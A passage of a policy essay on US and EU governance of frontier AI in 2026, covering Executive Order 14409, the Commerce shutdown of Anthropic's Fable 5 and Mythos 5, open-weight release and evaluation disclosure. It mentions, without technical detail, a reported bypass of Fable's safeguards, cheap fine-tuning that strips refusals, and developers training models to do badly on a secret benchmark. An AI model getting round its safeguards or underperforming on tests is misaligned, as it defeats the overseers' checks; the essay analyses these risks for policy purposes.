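Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of this case. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes his essay from two days before the government shut down his company's newest models. In it, he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside testing found unacceptable risks, with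 protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Political infighting over how restrictive and mandatory its testing programme should be had delayed it for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Section 3, on the release of frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a test and a voluntary framework.

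The test is a classified benchmark of a model's hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The order doesn't define the term further. It allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

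Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and security. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, not before public release, as news reports often describe it. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. The government could have it from 2 August. The order doesn't limit how long the banks can have the model before the public does, so the public's wait isn't limited to 30 days.

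A separate section directs CISA to help critical infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under its last clause, Section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3. The order's general provisions expressly preserve their powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could restrict a model under export law without breaching the order.

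The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says early review has some promise, since agencies might discover how a model could be abused before it is released to the public. But developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to reveal the risks. Government systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could also attract attackers.

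### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no basis for the restriction, according to News Times (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

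The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the two sides' differing accounts of the cause. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said that withdrawing models over findings like this would "essentially halt" new releases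 across the industry.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in Annex A to a new letter, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. As Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

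The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests.

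### The GPT-5.6 preview and the August framework

In late June, two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners before any wider release. Axios called this the first time that the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

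OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) described the users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Press reports went further, saying the administration was approving customers case by case. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release.

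The administration cleared the model on 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later, after a 13-day preview. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

An official told CBS News that the agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). They still hadn't published it on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed things outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters in practice because the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before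 launch.

On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. BIS can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*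 calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The letter's legal citations did not fit its restrictions well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted foreign nationals from all countries. Commerce also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

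A harder problem is identifying the export. When an engineer in Berlin sends Fable 5 a question and receives some code, the weights, which are the clearest example of controlled technology, stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights alone would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees but leave the engineer free to use the model. Rozenshtein notes that it might also exclude some of the researchers who could fix the safeguards.

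The code that the engineer receives does cross a border. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" for developing or using controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that explained how to build one might count as technology. But this theory would justify controlling only particular dangerous answers. The June letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to produce.

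To stop all foreign use, Commerce would probably have to argue that access to a running model is itself an export. For a foreigner inside the United States, access counts as an export to their home country only if it "releases" technology to them. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that potential access is not a release if it doesn't reveal the underlying technology, and a chat user never sees a model's weights or source code. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

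Commerce's best answer may be distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code engineers can sometimes reconstruct, with difficulty, from the finished program. Yet the regulations don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It's hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make access to an AI model an export when it doesn't have that effect for software.

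Congress seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Other legal routes also have problems. The Trump administration rescinded a Biden administration rule that had put model weights on the control list, and the law behind most economic sanctions exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

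Rozenshtein considers the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay, published after the letter's text became public, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain" and finds that most of the analogies weigh against Commerce. The essay's view seems stronger for a ban on all foreign use, though a narrower control on weights or specific outputs might survive. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a judge with little to decide.

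### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that the administration has built a licensing system without a law authorizing it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order establishes a "de facto involuntary" regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes much the same from the left. An article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute.

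The administration replies that companies join the framework voluntarily and that it already has the powers it used. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), he answered that the industry had now seen that the bureau could restrict a model whose developer didn't follow the order's pathway. His reply makes the programme sound much less voluntary than the order does. It also makes the programme depend on the contested reading of export law, since a developer confident of winning in court would have less reason to fear the letter.

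The secrecy is partly defensible. A developer that saw the benchmark's tasks could train its model to do badly on them, and publishing detailed results could show attackers which models to use. The government could keep the tasks and detailed results secret and still publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can contest it. The criteria for trusted partners may need more discretion, but an organisation left off the list still needs to know whom to ask.

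Kessler also confirmed that no other agency reviewed the June letter. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them before sending an "is informed" letter. Skipping that review speeds up the response to an emergency, but it also lets one department withdraw a product used around the world without any other department's agreement.

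Secrecy and speed make it harder to rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the June restriction, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated by declaring that "every passing day" vindicated the decision to drop the company. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a model and deny it to the other's. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, release its own.

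Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court when the export letter arrived. The designation rests on a different power, so it doesn't establish a motive for the letter, but it explains why some observers suspected one.

The treatment of GPT-5.6 is some evidence that the action against Anthropic was not retaliation. Less than two weeks after the letter, the administration asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back a model of similar ability. OpenAI was asked before launch, though, while Anthropic received an order after launch that cut off existing customers. OpenAI's earlier cooperation may partly explain the difference, as Axios reported that it had been discussing the release with officials since before the shutdown. But Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Even the Center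 for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Doubts about the evidence are harder to answer. Anthropic tested the examples in Amazon's report on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. One example also demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models tested on it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the report and access to those models could check it. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own centre for testing AI models, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

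The government can reply that a bypass of Fable is more worrying than the same bypass of a weaker model. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking ability. A minor bypass might be the first sign of a serious one. This is a good reason for urgent testing, and perhaps for a short pause. It doesn't show that 18 days of restrictions were proportionate to a finding that, by Anthropic's account, exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Kessler said the letter rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he didn't say what the evaluation had found.

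CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the shutdown also hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Government control over release is meant to protect people outside the company, but many of them had no say in the decision to take away a tool they were using for defence. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, but that the United States can regulate it at home without stifling competition.

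### What a statute could look like

Anthropic, OpenAI and many of the administration's critics want a more predictable process, though they disagree about how much power it should give the government. The Center for American Progress describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the issues, and urges Congress to keep working on a wider framework. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. According to the Congressional Research Service, a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would outline frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing.

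The Center has also proposed limits on any power to restrict a model. The table compares its design with the two instruments the administration used in 2026.

| Design | Trigger | Decision-maker | Time limit | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | NSA director, after consulting other officials | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court |
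| Commerce's June letter | The department's view of the risk | Commerce secretary, without required agreement from other departments | None; it applied "until further notice" | Only if somebody sues |
| Center for American Progress proposal | Risks from a frontier model, under requirements set by Congress | Executive branch, with a possible override by Congress | Temporary; Congress would set the length | Guaranteed, along with mandatory disclosure |

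The executive order's trigger is too narrow for some of the dangers that concern supporters of a gate. The benchmark would miss a model that was unusually good at biology but poor at hacking, while Amodei's four areas would cover it. The order tests a model's capabilities, whereas the June dispute was about whether safeguards would stop the public from using them. A statute would have to specify whether a very capable model can pass because its safeguards are strong, and who must test those safeguards.

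If the NSA made the decision, it would have the best intelligence close at hand. But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into them. Under a presidential memorandum of 5 June, the national security agencies must work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government is therefore a large customer of the companies whose products it would judge, and it could use a release decision to press for better terms. Amodei's plan would reduce this conflict of interest by having a qualified third party do the testing, although the government would still make the decision.

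A time limit matters because officials risk little by delaying a release, even when the delay hurts the developer. An official who approves a dangerous model will be blamed for it, but few people will notice the security flaws that defenders failed to find because a release was held for an extra month. A hold that ended automatically unless the government justified an extension would partly offset this incentive to delay. The limit would have to cover the whole period before public release, including the trusted partners' head start, or officials could prolong the head start instead.

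Court review would let the developer contest weak evidence before a neutral judge. The judge could examine classified material privately and still require the government to tell the company what the basic risk is. The Constitution may require such safeguards anyway. If courts treat a release licence as a restraint on speech, they will probably expect clear standards, a short deadline and a prompt hearing. Courts are also wary of agencies that claim major new powers under old laws, which is another reason for Congress to grant this power explicitly.

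Requiring government approval before launch would also address the complaint in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that control after deployment disrupts customers everywhere. The government would still want the power to suspend a model after launch, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. That power would work only while the developer still hosts the model.

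## The case for open weights that anyone may modify

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to the model within hours. It could not have cut off customers running downloaded weights on their own computers. Supporters of open weights see this as an advantage of open release, which opponents consider its main danger.

The dispute intensified in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. American officials considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that they accused of distilling American models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google and OpenAI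 also signed, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

### What open release offers

Independent research is perhaps the strongest argument for publishing weights. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some of this work is impossible through a chat window or an API. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models and sells hosted fine-tuning, writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that researchers needed to study open weights directly to discover how shallow refusal training is. The developer of a closed model could let selected researchers inspect its weights, but it would then be choosing who scrutinizes its work. Even with open weights, nobody can repeat a model's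 training without the data and the code.

Privacy matters most to organisations with sensitive records. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can fine-tune it on patient notes without sending them to anyone. A bank that runs its own model can test its network without leaving a record of unfixed flaws on Anthropic's servers for 30 days. Both lose this privacy if they rent the open model from a hosting company, which then handles their data.

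Much of this value comes from models well below the frontier. The letter itself recommends "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems", and summarising patient notes does not require the ability to hack a power company. The privacy argument therefore supports open release in general better than publication of the most capable models.

The signatories argue that open weights create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application builders as well as among model developers. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A Brookings article adds that a closed developer will build only a few harnesses (the software that turns a model into a product such as a coding assistant), while anyone can build and sell harnesses for an open model. Outsiders can also build harnesses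 on a closed model's API, but the developer can raise the price or withdraw the model.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Some companies can profit from a free model. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run it, and Microsoft rents out servers, so both had a commercial reason to sign the letter. Closed developers have the opposite interest. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

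Self-reliance gives governments outside the United States a further reason to want open weights. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 and marketed it with a promise of access without borders. A day later, Graylin and Rosenwasser report, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. An article in Just Security argues that most governments and universities will never be able to build a frontier model from scratch, so they will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that open models "enable sovereignty", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

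Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, replies that free weights can create another kind of dependence. She argues that China is repeating Huawei's telecoms strategy by giving the weights away, selling the technology around them, and controlling what users come to depend on. Both sides are partly right, because Rio can keep using its copy of Qwen whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it still relies on Alibaba for the next version.

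The next version of an open-weight model may not be open. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Some observers took Xi Jinping's statement in July that "we must … encourage open source and openness" as settled policy, but he also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech.

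The remaining argument is that open weights limit the power of companies and governments over AI, because anyone can use an open-weight model without asking Anthropic, OpenAI or the US government. The letter's signatories add that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", which intruders can breach and which may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

### The case against

Amodei set out the case against open weights in a July post for Anthropic. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and worries only about models powerful enough to help someone carry out a cyberattack or biological attack. He writes that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them after release.

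Few people can retrain the largest models, because the work takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk at the frontier. But a single group can publish a copy without safeguards, which people with no special skills can then use. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident, and a hospital that adapts a model to its patient notes may not notice that this has happened.

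A developer that cannot see requests may never learn whether its model was used in a particular attack, so it learns less about what to fix in its next model. People who run the model themselves can leave out the hidden markers that help platforms recognise AI-generated text and video.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Before publishing, a developer therefore has to allow for abilities that its testers missed and modification methods that nobody has invented yet. This favours waiting when the evidence is poor, though waiting also withholds the model from researchers, small companies and defenders who would have used it.

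Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree most directly about defence. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that many teams will find and fix more flaws than a few will. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he fears that a very capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants testing to settle such questions before release.

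Supporters of open weights can reply that closed models fail too. Thieves may steal the weights, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that hosted fine-tuning can also override safeguards. This narrows the difference between open and closed release, but a host that discovers the problem can still delete the retrained model.

Experience so far gives only limited reassurance. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and they warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of the models available at the time, but much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

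### Conditions between a ban and free release

Anthropic and the letter's signatories both reject a ban on open weights as a category. Amodei adds that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. How much a developer must do before publishing a model's weights is still disputed. An article in Tech Policy Press says the industry's campaign "overshot its mark", because the arguments against a ban do not justify exempting open models from duties to reduce risk.

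Several proposals make those duties increase with a model's capability. Amodei wants his mandatory tests to cover every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and supports exempting the weaker models that start-ups and universities typically build. He admits that the tests would be effective only if they were global, which would require China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too.

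Özcan and colleagues would let a developer release a model's weights only when credible evidence shows that the risks are manageable. They object that one company can now release a model with minimal evaluation even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release openly. They also warn against a single rule for all open-weight models, since some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others.

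Tse and colleagues tie the duties to how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that matches them needs standardised evaluation, and one well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance. This scale spares small developers most of the work, but it also means that an open model of unchanged ability moves into a lighter category if the best closed model becomes more dangerous.

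The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, proposes a safe harbour in antitrust law, a provision that protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets certain conditions. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress to let them cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models, without breaking competition rules. In return, each laboratory that claims the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

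They want a schedule because American companies now release open models irregularly, so software developers cannot plan around them and often choose Qwen or DeepSeek. The independent evaluation is meant to keep dangerous models off the schedule. Its design would matter a great deal, because a laboratory that disliked open release might be glad to see its model fail, and a government eager to compete with China might press the evaluators to let it pass.

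The proposal would not protect a developer from lawsuits over misuse of a model that had passed the tests. A safe harbour from that liability would reward testing more directly, but victims would bear the loss whenever the tests missed something.

Thinking Machines proposes a staged release, in which the developer moves towards open weights only as far as the evidence allows. The developer might begin by giving defenders early access to a hosted model so that they can patch their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the developer's servers to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine its weights and internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. The company does not treat these stages as a fixed sequence, and the developer may never release the weights openly.

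Before publishing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines ran internal tests and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested whether the models would help with weapons and cyberattacks. The company also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests, because it could not rely on them to keep refusing after release. Even after this retraining, neither model gave more help on the dangerous tasks than open-weight models already available to download, so the company judged the added risk to be small.

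That comparison measures marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. It is a sensible standard for one model but a weak one for a long series. Suppose each new open model is 5% more capable than the best one before it. Each release adds little, but after ten the best open model is 63% more capable than at the start. Tse and colleagues recognise the problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence should move a model to the next stage, or what should stop it.

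### The November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues published the most detailed of these proposals in November 2026. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. They took an existing framework for frontier models and replaced the measures that depend on the developer's control of the service, such as identity checks and request filters, with measures that still work after the weights are published. The new framework covers six stages, from identifying risks to governing them after release, and applies only to open-weight models at or near the frontier.

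To set a threshold, the developer considers four things together:

- where people will run the model, and under what oversight;
- who might misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with resources like the developer's own;
- what the most skilled of them could get out of it by retraining it;
- how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three outweigh the last. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in two years, once hospitals have better defences. Resilience also varies between countries, but people in any country can download the weights. The framework does not specify whether the developer should plan for the best-defended country or the worst-defended one.

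Tse and colleagues set a lower limit for a published model than for a hosted one, because a published model reaches every kind of user and the developer cannot monitor any of them. Heron, the invented model from earlier, could stay on the public service if it solved fewer than 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Before publishing Heron's weights, the developer would test a version its own staff had retrained to be as dangerous as possible, and might require a score below 40. If Heron solved 35 tasks before retraining and 45 after, it would qualify for the public service but not for open release. The framework gives no figure for how much lower the limit should be.

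The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified to cause harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with added safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or host the model while evaluating a release |
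| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone release |

In practice, only a green model qualifies for immediate open release. The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners evaluated before the company widened access and offered an API. Z.AI published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Z.AI itself, which also decided when the evidence was good enough.

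Because controls are weak after release, the framework relies mainly on measures taken before it. It favours leaving hazardous material out of the training data, which appears to be one of the more durable defences. It also calls for new tests whenever the developer makes a material change to the data, the training or the tools a model can use. After release, platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope become the main places to check users' identity and monitor downloads. The platforms' reach is limited because people who upload modified copies often drop the original restrictions on use.

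If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework's only remedies are responses by the wider community, such as warnings and better defences. It also leaves out loss-of-control risks, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes them worse. The framework is voluntary. It relies on an overall judgement, where a regulator would probably want a fixed test, so two developers could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

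### What export controls can reach

Once anyone can download a model's weights, the government has no transaction to license. The Biden administration's rule on model weights, since rescinded, did not cover published weights. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would probably be easy to get around and ineffective, and might reduce the United States' influence.

American law also has little power over a developer in Beijing. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes in a report that the risks will persist regardless of American policy unless other capable countries also restrict weights.

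Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The clearest is before publication, while an American developer still has the only copy of the weights. Another is hardware. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that tighter chip controls would also make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law.

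The government can also act against specific companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could sanction Chinese laboratories. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several to its Entity List, which SiliconANGLE says would effectively have kept American companies from using their models without a licence. Such measures would put pressure on the laboratories and discourage law-abiding businesses from using the models, but they would not remove copies from the computers of people who ignore the law.

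### Whether weights are speech

A law that required American developers to get a licence before publishing weights would raise a free speech question. The closest precedent concerns encryption. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, export the source code for an encryption algorithm or the paper that described it. He sued, and a district court held that the First Amendment protected both (Rozenshtein, Lawfare, 2024).

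Rozenshtein doubts that the ruling extends to weights, because programmers write source code in a language other people can read, whereas weights are closer to instructions for a machine. Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that a language model is pure speech. The research case for open weights gives this view some support, because interpretability researchers study weights to learn from them. But most people download a model to use it, and a government that licensed weights would be worried about what the model can do, regardless of any ideas the file might express.

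Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether model weights are speech and argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless. That seems prudent, because these protections would shield developers from arbitrary license refusals even if judges decide that weights are not speech.

### Who answers for a modified model

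The European Union has gone furthest in deciding when a person who fine-tunes a model takes on legal duties for it. Under its AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider, so the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines in July 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the person becomes a provider only by significantly changing how general or how capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it carries, meaning its potential for harm on a large scale.

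The European Commission uses computing power as its indicator of when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. According to its *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. The new provider only has to document its own changes and the data it added. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

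Suppose that Heron's developer used 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations of training. One-third of that is 2 × 10²⁴. Three people download the weights and retrain them:

| Modifier | Compute used | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university adds a language | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.005% | No |
| An anonymous user removes the refusals | 10¹⁹ FLOP | Less than 0.001% | No |
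| A software company retrains the model heavily | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | Yes |

The test spares the university a burden that would serve little purpose. But removing safeguards takes so little computing that the test also misses the anonymous user, who has made Heron more dangerous than either of the others has. The Commission could argue that this user has significantly changed the model's systemic risk, which is the underlying question. But its FAQ presents the one-third figure as the test, so that argument would be hard to win, even if the Commission could find the person.

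If the modifier cannot find out how much compute the original model took, the limit is fixed at one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for one without, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. If Heron carries no systemic risk and its developer keeps the total secret, the limit drops from 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²², or one-sixtieth as much. A company that used 10²³ FLOP to modify Heron would then become a provider, which it would not if the developer had disclosed the total.

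The one-third test appears to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July summary that covers the rules for general-purpose models, reports no change to it. But the Commission listed a review of compute thresholds among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), so the figures could still change. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules.

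The original developer of a modified model keeps its duties under the EU AI Act. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, but not if the model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest open-weight models therefore face the same requirements as closed ones, including evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

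California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ in later training would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and exceed the threshold.

The result seems to change if a stranger downloads the weights and does the later training. The statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, and the stranger's 3 × 10²⁵ falls well short of the threshold. In Europe the same stranger would become a provider, because 3 × 10²⁵ is more than a third of 8 × 10²⁵.

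Neither law decides who compensates the victims when a modified model causes harm, and Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for malicious modification as an open question. Even a ban in the licence may do little. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models despite such a ban. A hospital attacked with a modified copy of Heron probably could not find the person who modified it. It might sue the original developer or the platform that hosted the copy, but either could argue that a stranger's retraining caused the harm.

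## The cases for publishing and for withholding evaluation results

A hospital can prepare for attacks made with a new AI model only if somebody tells it what the model can do. That somebody is usually the developer, which runs dangerous capability evaluations before a release and reports some of the results in a system card. System cards often look like scientific papers, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that many omit basic details of how the tests worked and that developers tend to produce them on tight commercial schedules.

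### What publication makes possible

Outsiders who don't know a test's result can't tell whether the developer kept to its safety framework. Once OpenAI announced that Astra met the "Critical" cyber threshold, anyone could compare the safeguards the company's framework called for with the ones OpenAI described.

Developers also have strong reasons to make their results look reassuring. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies in other industries have distorted safety evidence they controlled. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller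 Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

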